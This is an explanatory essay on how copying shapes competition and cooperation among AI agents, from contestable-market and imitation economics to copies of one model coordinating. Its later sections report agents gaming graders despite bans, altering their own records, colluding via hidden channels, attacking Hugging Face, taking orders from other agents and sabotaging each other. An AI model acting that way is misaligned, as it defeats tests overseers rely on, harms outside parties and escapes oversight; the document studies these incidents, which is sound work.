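An agent that copies another's function can also sell it. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that the threat of new sellers can keep prices low even when a market has only one seller. If that seller charges more than its costs, a rival can enter, undercut it, take its customers and leave when the price falls. The seller can deter rivals only by setting a price that just covers its costs.

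The argument holds only if a newcomer can offer the same quality at the same cost, can leave without losing what it spent to enter, and has time to win customers before the existing seller cuts its price.

A small calculation shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a code review costs 40 to carry out, buyers will pay up to 100, and entering the market costs F, which the newcomer can't recover. If it can sell T reviews before the existing seller responds, entry pays when the price p satisfies

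(p − 40) × T > F.

The existing seller can therefore charge up to 40 + F/T without attracting a rival, as long as buyers will pay it. With F = 600 and T = 20, that limit is 70. If the newcomer can sell 200 reviews before the response, the limit falls to 43. If the newcomer can sell only five, entry doesn't pay even at 100, so the existing seller can charge the full monopoly price.

Cheap copying lowers F, but pricing software also lowers T, because a seller can respond to a rival within seconds. If F drops from 600 to 60 and T drops from 20 to 2, the limit is still 70. Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds raised this objection to the theory in 1983, arguing that existing sellers can usually change prices faster than rivals can enter. Joseph Stiglitz (1987) went further, arguing that even a very small unrecoverable cost would keep a rival out if competition would push the price down to cost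 as soon as the rival arrived.

Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston found in 1987 that airlines that might enter a route held down fares less than airlines already flying it. The industry had looked like a good example of a contestable market because aircraft can move between routes. The threat of entry may be similarly limited among AI agents. A newcomer may be able to copy a skill for almost nothing, but getting security approval and winning customers' trust can be slow, and the newcomer can't recover the money spent on them if it leaves. Customers can help by signing long contracts with newcomers, which gives the existing seller less chance to respond.

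Qi and colleagues designed their auction to make entry easy. An agent consists of two prompts, a fixed bid and some money. The system gives each new agent a bid slightly above those of the agents it competes with, so it wins the first auction it is eligible for. In the earlier example, a verifier bid 6 for a turn that earned it 10. If a copy enters and bids 6.5, the profit from verifying falls from 4 to 3.5, and the executor that acted before it receives 6.5 instead of 6. More copies could push the bid towards 10 and remove the profit from verifying, but that money would go to the executor rather than to a customer.

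### Keeping a divided market divided

Copying also affects sellers that have already divided a market. In the two-good market described earlier, where the price of each good is 100 − Q/2, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms copy each other's methods, each can make both goods for 40 a unit.

In the non-collusive benchmark, each firm then makes 40 units of each good. The price is 60, and a firm earns 20 × 40 = 800 on each good, or 1,600 in total. If the firms divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of one good, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800, as before.

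A firm that breaks the arrangement does best to add 30 units of its rival's good. This lowers the price of that good to 55 and earns the firm an extra 15 × 30 = 450 for one round. If both firms then return to the benchmark, the patience threshold is

(2,250 − 1,800) / (2,250 − 1,600) = 0.69.

| Per firm, per round | One good costs 40 and the other 50 | Both goods cost 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with the market divided | 1,800 | 1,800 |
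| Extra profit in the round of entry | 200 | 450 |
| Profit at the benchmark | 1,444 | 1,600 |
| Patience threshold | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The threshold rises for two reasons. Entering the rival's market earns more, and the competition that follows hurts less.

A division that continues after copying is also more harmful and harder to justify. It no longer saves production costs, because neither firm is better at making either good. Buyers lose 700 on each good compared with the benchmark, up from 444 when costs were unequal.

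But a threshold of 0.69 won't stop patient agents, such as those Keppo and colleagues told to use a weight of 0.95. The threshold also depends on how the firms respond to entry. Dilip Abreu showed in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) that a short, severe punishment followed by a return to collusion can work better than a permanent return to competition.

Suppose that after any entry, each firm makes 60 units of each good for one round, which drives the price down to 40 and profits to zero. They then divide the market again. A firm could refuse to take part in the punishment and earn 900 that round by making only 30 units of each good. If the firms then repeat the punishment, refusing costs it 1,800 in the next round. A weight of 0.5 on the next round is enough to deter both refusal and entry, so the firms can keep the market divided at a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.69.

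An outside firm that copies the same methods is a bigger problem for the pair because it has no protected market to lose. It would earn 450 on each good even if all three firms competed in both, so the pair can't deter it by threatening to compete. They would have to include it in the arrangement or pay it to stay out.

### Who pays to develop a skill

Someone has to create a skill before anyone can copy it. Suppose a better method of testing code costs 1,000 to develop and earns its owner an extra 100 per round until rivals copy it. After that, competition removes the extra profit. With a weight of 0.95 on each following round, T rounds of exclusive use are worth

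100 × (1 − 0.95ᵀ) / (1 − 0.95) = 2,000 × (1 − 0.95ᵀ).

| Rounds before rivals copy the skill | Value of exclusive use | Worth developing for 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | No |
| 5 | 452 | No |
| 10 | 803 | No |
| 14 | 1,025 | Yes |
| 20 | 1,283 | Yes |
| Never copied | 2,000 | Yes |

The developer needs at least 14 rounds before rivals catch up. If rivals can copy the skill at once, nobody who wants only the extra profit will develop it, even if it would be worth far more than 1,000 to users. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that once an invention exists, it does the most good if everyone can use it freely, but free use gives inventors less reason to create it.

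Other advantages can make up for a short delay before rivals copy the skill. Suppose the developer still earns an extra 30 a round after that, because customers trust it or it has better data. Seven rounds of exclusive use are then enough to cover the cost.

The owner can also keep the skill secret. Some scientists who contributed skills to SkillBuffBench kept ownership of them, and Dong and colleagues published only each skill's purpose, not its text. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a rival can learn from the agent's outputs.

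Copying has the opposite effect when one organisation owns all the agents. If a company runs 20 agents and each gains 100 a round from the new method, the company recovers its 1,000 within the first round. It develops the skill because the agents can copy it. An outside developer can also benefit if others share their improvements. Lan and colleagues found that a skill file adapted for a smaller model also raised the larger model's score on spreadsheets from 67.5% to at least 76.5%.

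### Copying what a rival does

An agent that copies a rival's ability gains a new option but still has to decide how to use it. It can also copy the rival's behaviour, such as its output or prices, and this can affect competition much more than copying the ability does.

In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) studied firms that choose how much to produce by copying whichever firm earned the most in the last round, but occasionally choose a different amount by mistake. He showed that when the firms have equal costs and mistakes are rare, they almost always produce the amount at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit. This outcome is more competitive than the non-collusive benchmark and leaves the firms no profit.

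The two-good market shows why. Two firms make one of the goods at a cost of 40 per unit. At the benchmark, each makes 40 units and earns 800. If one firm raises its output to 50, the price drops from 60 to 55. Its profit falls to 750, so the change is a mistake, but the other firm's profit falls further, to 600. The other firm then copies the one that earned more, and each earns 500.

| Output of each firm | Profit of each | One firm moves to | Its profit | Its rival's profit | Does the rival copy it? |
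|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | 40 | 1,000 | 750 | Yes |
| 40 | 800 | 50 | 750 | 600 | Yes |
| 50 | 500 | 60 | 300 | 250 | Yes |
| 60 | 0 | 70 | −350 | −300 | No |

As long as the price is above 40, the firm that sells more earns more than its rival. Copying therefore moves both firms towards 60 units each, where the price is 40, even if they start by colluding at 30 units each. If one firm then cuts its output from 60 to 50, the price rises to 45, but that firm earns only 250 while its rival earns 300, so the rival has no reason to copy the cut.

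The firms in this example compare themselves only with each other. A firm that compared its current and past profits would notice that they fell with each increase beyond 40 units.

### Tests with people

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999) tested this prediction with 120 people. In groups of four, each person acted as a rival firm for 40 rounds. Each firm would produce 19.8 units at the non-collusive benchmark, about 12.4 under full collusion, and about 24.8 if price equalled cost.

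Huck and colleagues varied what the participants knew. Some could see each rival's output and profit, which is all that imitation requires. Some knew about demand and costs and had a calculator that showed the most profitable response to what the others had produced. Some had both kinds of information. Information about rivals made the markets more competitive, while information about demand and costs made them less so. Some people copied the top earner and others worked out their best response.

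Small differences between firms should weaken this effect. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that Vega-Redondo's result fails if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs and firms can change their output in small enough steps. Suppose that in the market above one firm receives a bonus of 1 each round. Both firms make 60 units until the one with the bonus cuts its output to 59. It then earns 29.5 from sales while its rival earns 30, but the bonus raises its total to 30.5. The rival copies the cut, not realising that the bonus made the difference. In simulations with somewhat larger differences between firms, profits rose by more than 35%.

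People didn't behave this way in an experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, who put 45 students into groups of three for 60 rounds and gave one member of some groups a bonus of 50 points a round. The students saw each other's choices and earnings but didn't know how the game calculated profits. Average output was 34.1 units without the bonus and 34.7 with it, compared with a benchmark of 30 and a fully competitive level of 40. Excluding the bonus, profits were about 40% below the benchmark in both cases.

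Longer play reversed the result. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), groups of two or three played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Markets became very competitive within 50 rounds, as in earlier experiments. But after about 100 rounds output was falling, and it kept falling until it was well below the benchmark. Pairs came close to full collusion, and groups of three also colluded heavily on average.

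Over time, the players seem to have shifted from copying the top earner to matching the others' output, whatever it earned. They also continued changes in output that had raised their own profit and reversed those that had lowered it. A firm gains little from raising output if its rivals quickly do the same. If they also match a cut, everyone can return to higher profits. These players reached collusion without learning to calculate their best response.

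Whether imitation increases competition therefore depends on what the agents copy and for how long. This matters for language models because they can read a long record of past rounds. An agent may stop copying the top earner if it sees in that record that copying has lowered everyone's earnings.

Firms can also copy each other's decision rules. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) analysed firms that can switch between copying the top earner and choosing the best response to what the others last produced. The firms tend to adopt the rule with the highest average profit so far.

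In the example market, suppose two imitators have each made 60 units per round for 100 rounds and earned nothing. One switches to best response by mistake, cuts its output to 30 and earns 450. The other still makes 60 and earns 900, but its average from imitation over all rounds so far is only about 9, so it may switch too. Both then end up at the benchmark of 40 units each.

Ding and colleagues proved that several long-run results are then possible. Price may equal cost, or the firms may settle at the benchmark. If there are more than two firms, and they make mistakes in choosing rules as often as in choosing output, they may also settle at the collusive output.

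### Users who copy each other's agents

The people who use AI agents may do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agent. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the attitudes were Collective, which favours the group, and Selfish.

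Each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into short programs. The agents used these programs to play three games in groups of 4 or 64, with 20 rounds per game. They couldn't communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated.

- In the public goods game, agents decide whether to contribute to a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.
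- In the common resource game, agents choose how heavily to use a stock that regrows, such as a forest.

After each set of games, every user looked at one other user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(their payoff − own payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user who earned 0.4 and met one who earned 0.6 would copy that set-up 55% of the time. Even the largest possible gap raises the chance to only 73%. A user who copied a set-up received a new program written by that model with that attitude, not the successful program itself. Willis and colleagues also gave users a small chance of changing their model or attitude at random.

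The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with the Collective attitude | Welfare | Most common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
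| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

Selfish set-ups took over in large groups, and welfare collapsed. Group size matters because an agent that contributes 1 in the public goods game gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, which nearly doubles its net loss. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents. Such a group earns 2 per agent per round, compared with 1 when nobody contributes, so other users may copy its members.

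The choice of model also mattered. Gemini's programs did well with the common resource in groups of 4 even when they were Selfish, and Gemini spread to 84% of users. Increasing the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 changed little. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to payoff differences, the Collective attitude generally became rarer, which supports the view that copying successful users caused its decline.

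The process resembles Vega-Redondo's. In any round of the public goods game, an agent that keeps its money earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group, just as the firm with the larger output earns more than its rival. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games that includes the use of common resources. Copying the top earner gives buyers lower prices when sellers do it, but it destroys a forest when the users copy whoever cuts the most.

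The simulation leaves out the cost of switching models, brand loyalty and any other reason for choosing an agent besides its payoff. These would probably slow the spread of successful set-ups. It also gives every agent the same job, so it can't show whether distinct roles would have protected the cooperative agents.

Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations and communication could help large groups cooperate. That may be good advice for agents that share a resource, but rival sellers can use communication to fix prices, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game.

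## How copies of one model behave together

Rival sellers usually need messages or a long shared history to coordinate. Copies of one model might cooperate or collude without any contact, because each responds to a situation much as the others do. They can also interfere with each other.

### Why copies choose alike

A language model reads text and gives each possible next word a probability. The software that runs the model draws one word and repeats the process. Two copies that read the same text start with the same probabilities, so they often give the same answer even though the software draws separately for each.

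Anthropic saw this in tasks where its agents had almost unlimited choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop." They could have done this without coordinating, because if each agent independently picks that name with probability 0.6, an average of 18 out of 30 will choose it.

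In a writing workshop where Anthropic suggested no subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

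Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It still expects them to vary less than people would in the same situation.

### Matching choices in a single game

Suppose two copies share a test server for an hour and will never meet again. Each can take turns on the server (cooperate) or fill it with its own tests (defect). The table shows what an agent earns.

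| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns more by defecting no matter what the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Now suppose an agent thinks the other's choice will match its own with probability p. If it cooperates, it can expect 3p. If it defects, it can expect p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating looks better when

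3p > 5 − 4p, which gives p > 5/7, or about 0.71.

With p = 0.9, for example, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because they think an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Cooperating is good news because it suggests that a copy will cooperate too.

Causal decision theorists reject this argument for cooperating, because an agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's choice. The two choices match because the copies share a model. If the other copy cooperates with probability r, cooperating earns 3r and defecting earns 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, so defecting is better by 1 + r whatever r is.

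Evidential theorists reply that two evidential reasoners earn 3 each, while two causal reasoners earn 1 each. The philosopher David Lewis, a causal theorist, answered a similar challenge in 1981 by saying that some situations reward irrational choices. A causal theorist can add that an agent paired with a cooperator would have earned 5 by defecting.

Douglas Hofstadter tried the same payoffs on people in 1983. He asked 20 friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and each choice applied against all 19 others. He thought equally rational people in the same position would reach the same conclusion, and that seeing this should lead them to cooperate. Only six cooperated, and they earned $15 each, while the 14 defectors earned $43 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

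A high rate of matching isn't enough to justify cooperation, even for an evidential reasoner. Suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time and each copy knows this. Two copies then make the same choice 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But a copy that defects learns nothing new about its partner, which still cooperates with probability 0.9. Defecting therefore scores 4.6 on average, and cooperating scores 2.7.

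An agent's own choice is evidence about what another copy will do only if the agent is unsure how their shared model tends to behave. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to cooperate 90% or 10% of the time. The chance that its partner cooperates is then 0.82 if the agent cooperates and 0.18 if it defects. The expected payoff is 2.46 for cooperating and 1.72 for defecting.

The dispute matters less to a developer who decides how all the copies will behave. That decision causes both copies' choices, so even a developer who reasons causally would make them cooperate and earn 3 each instead of 1. Whether cooperation is desirable depends on what the copies cooperate on. If a coder and a reviewer are copies, and "cooperating" means approving each other's untested work, the user is better off when they defect.

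### Cooperating with similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, describes a way for similar agents to cooperate that a causal reasoner can accept. Two owners each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Before acting, each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are, with random error. A simple program cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

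In their example, each program earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. The difference between the programs is the gap between their thresholds, and the random error is between 0 and 1. If both owners set a threshold of 1, the programs always cooperate.

Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to exploit the other. The gap is now 0.1, so that owner's program cooperates 80% of the time and the other program 90%. The owner's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, because the change makes the other program defect more often. Neither owner gains by lowering its threshold, so cooperation can last even though the programs meet only once.

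The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earns 5, as in the server example, an owner that lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.75 raises its payoff from 3 to 3.125. The highest shared threshold that neither owner gains by lowering is then two-thirds, and the programs cooperate only two-thirds of the time.

Owners can also settle on programs that always defect. Programs that Oesterheld and colleagues trained from random starting points generally ended up defecting. Programs reached partial cooperation after extra training that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. Similar agents therefore cooperate only if they can detect the similarity and have learned to respond to it.

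### Copies that share a goal

Copies can also cooperate because they have the same goals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered software that closely imitates particular human brains and is easy to copy. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but they could also override human values. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a looser arrangement in which copies of one person form a clan and trust each other more than outsiders.

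A shared goal removes the dilemma. If both copies care only about their combined earnings, mutual cooperation is worth 6, one-sided cooperation 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating then raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if it defects, so evidential and causal reasoners would both cooperate.

Copies of a language model don't automatically share a goal. If two copies both have the instruction "maximise your own profit," each has a different profit to maximise. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one program into different languages, and they sabotaged each other.

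### When copies get in each other's way

Sometimes copies would do better by acting differently from one another. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Copies can avoid this problem if they follow a rule that makes them act differently. Suppose 30 agents want one slot, and nobody gets it if two or more ask at once. If each asks with probability 1/30, there is a 37% chance that exactly one asks. If the agents are numbered and take turns in that order, one gets the slot every time, so a number is the only role each agent needs here.

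Anthropic's agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their earnings. An agent that expected the others to make the same choice would have had a reason to keep cooperating. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs, the number of runs, or a comparison with groups of different models. The result therefore shows that copies can fail together, but not how much more often they do than other agents.

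Telling a model that it is playing against itself doesn't reliably make it cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had four models play a repeated public goods game, telling them either that they were playing against other AI agents or that they were playing against themselves. What the models were told significantly changed how much they cooperated, but whether cooperation rose or fell depended on the setting.

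Giving copies different information can fail too. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to just one agent each pointed to the right one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. Human groups have the same weakness, so a shared model may not be the cause. Still, a designer who gives each copy different evidence can't assume that the group will use it.

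### Mixed groups and groups of copies

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compares how different models and copies of one model behave in a group chat, using 208 runs and 13,786 messages. In most runs, the agents planned a food-delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a deadline of three months. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name and the names of the others, but no role.

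Two language models labelled each message for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing or giving technical detail, and a person checked 609 of the labels. El Kandoussi then scored how similar the agents' behaviour was, from 0 (two agents had no behaviours in common) to 1 (they showed the same behaviours in the same proportions).

| Group | Runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Seven different models | 21 | 0.56 |
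| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 |
| Different models, real model names shown | 21 | 0.77 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 15 | 0.56 |
| Different models, agent not told its own name | 15 | 0.68 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 15 | 0.89 |

The copies behaved much more alike than the different models did. But the different models became as similar as the copies when El Kandoussi removed the prompt, so using different models doesn't guarantee different behaviour. Using real model names also made the agents more alike, as they all focused more on technical detail and led and agreed less.

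The comparison between mixed groups and groups of copies has two weaknesses. El Kandoussi tested copies of only one model, and copies of another model might have varied more. The mixed groups also included an eighth agent, and El Kandoussi expected it to fail because its model was no longer available. The groups of copies had no such agent, so part of the difference could come from the other agents' reactions to its failure.

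In the 21 standard runs, agents responded to the failed agent 13 times. Eight times they only noted that it was missing, twice they took over its work, and three times they reassigned it. El Kandoussi concludes that groups naturally redistribute work when an agent fails, but they did so only five times in 21 runs, which is too few for a designer to rely on.

When El Kandoussi also ran each model alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the five main behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. The difference doesn't prove much, because an agent on its own has nobody to lead or agree with.

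The study measured how the agents talked, not whether they cooperated or made good plans. It also didn't give the eight copies different roles, so it doesn't show how far instructions can offset the effects of sharing a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a very large group of agents coordinated even though OpenAI, their developer, had tried to keep them apart. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. Many tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

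According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

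The agents' main motive was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept their cheating. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
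| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Summarizing the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, even though they tried to alter their own records.

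This was collusion because the agents worked together to get better scores in a way that harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face. They also divided up the work without a designer assigning them roles. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others coordinated parts of the attack, looked after shared files or recruited volunteers. The agents developed rules for who could change shared resources and when others could veto a plan.

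Some agents ran tests that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. This resembles Shulman's superorganism, but many of these volunteers had little to sacrifice, because they thought they had already lost their chance of a valid score. Other agents hesitated, and recruiters pressured one of them by arguing that its score was already worthless while the test could save hundreds of others.

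Sharing a model seems to have helped the agents coordinate. They often understood very short, cryptic messages immediately, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two agents also apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

But there are other explanations. The agents shared a problem and could discuss it at length, so they didn't have to rely on similar reasoning. Anderson reports that OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on training that taught agents to take direction from others. An agent with that habit might obey an unfamiliar agent running a different model just as readily. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, although they came from the same company and may have had similar training.

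Very few agents objected. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours joined the attack, although agents often recognised that it was outside their task. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Anderson, writing as METR's report came out, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

### The mathematics swarm

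Google DeepMind published a study in September 2026 in which many more agents objected. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the set-up. All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each had its own mathematical persona and a separate workspace. They were told to prove 71 mathematical statements without cheating, and they could use a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs.

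The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. Because the library stored every accepted proof, other agents could read the false ones and copy the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to pass the remaining 34 problems.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives DeepMind's breakdown of how the agents responded.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
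|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used the cheat |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working without noticing |

If the first three groups include every agent that noticed the cheat, 24 of those 38 (63%) opposed it. Whistleblowers examined the false proofs, warned others, refused to continue, or asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. One confirmed that the method worked, chose not to use it, and posted a public warning before leaving.

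The converts changed their minds for two main reasons. They saw that nobody had punished the cheats, so the threat in their instructions began to look like a bluff. They were also losing to the cheats, because each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted answer, and an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof only to find that a cheat had already closed the problem.

The whistleblowers didn't stop the cheating. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run. Clark notes that the agents also had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof or punish the agent that submitted it.

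Copies of one model took opposite positions on the same question. Each agent had a different persona and saw different things at different times, and chance also affected its choices. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but it doesn't describe a version without personas, so it isn't clear whether the personas made any difference.

### Why one group objected

The Indian Express reports that DeepMind recommends giving agents open channels that people can monitor, because agents without them may build hidden ones. The mathematics study offers some support for this, since the library let honest agents find the false proofs. But the library also let the cheat spread, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

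| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Improvised and forbidden | Provided and open to all |
| Effect of one agent's cheating on others | Could help them | Took problems away from them |
| Tasks | Often impossible | 37 of 71 solved honestly |
| Who learned about the cheating | Mostly agents already looking for a way to cheat | Any agent that read the library |
| Model | Mostly one internal OpenAI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
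| Personas | Agents chose their own names | Assigned |
| Size and length | About 1,200 agents over several days | 100 agents in under an hour and a half |

Rivalry may explain why DeepMind's agents reported each other as much as the open channels do. A DeepMind agent lost credit whenever another cheated, so it could gain by exposing the cheat. At OpenAI, one agent's false score didn't hurt the others, and a method that worked for one might work for all. Competition also pushed five of DeepMind's agents into cheating.

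Selection could explain much of the difference too. As Anderson points out, OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so most honest agents would never have seen it. In DeepMind's study, honest and dishonest agents used the same library, so those who found out included more agents that might object.

An experiment could test whether agents object to cheating because they have open channels or because they are rivals. Copies of one model would work on the same mathematics problems under four conditions, with and without an open library, and with and without a rule that closes each problem after the first accepted answer. If open channels cause the objections, whistleblowers should appear even when cheating doesn't hurt the other agents. If rivalry is the cause, whistleblowers should become rare when agents can still submit answers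 after one has been accepted.

### What a role prompt can change

A role prompt gives a copy different text to read. This can prevent duplicate work, as when one copy is told to "test the payment code" and another to "test the login page". It can also give copies conflicting goals, as the translation experiment showed. But it can't give a copy knowledge that the model lacks, so a reviewer may still miss the same faults as a coder running on the same model.

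Other things an agent reads can also override its role prompt. OpenAI's agents had instructions for their own tasks but took on work for strangers. Some of DeepMind's agents stopped believing the ban on cheating after they saw others ignore it. Permissions are harder to override with a message, because the software can block an action whatever the agent believes.

Permissions also determine whether an honest copy can do anything about a problem. Twenty-four of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating, but none had the power to reject a proof.
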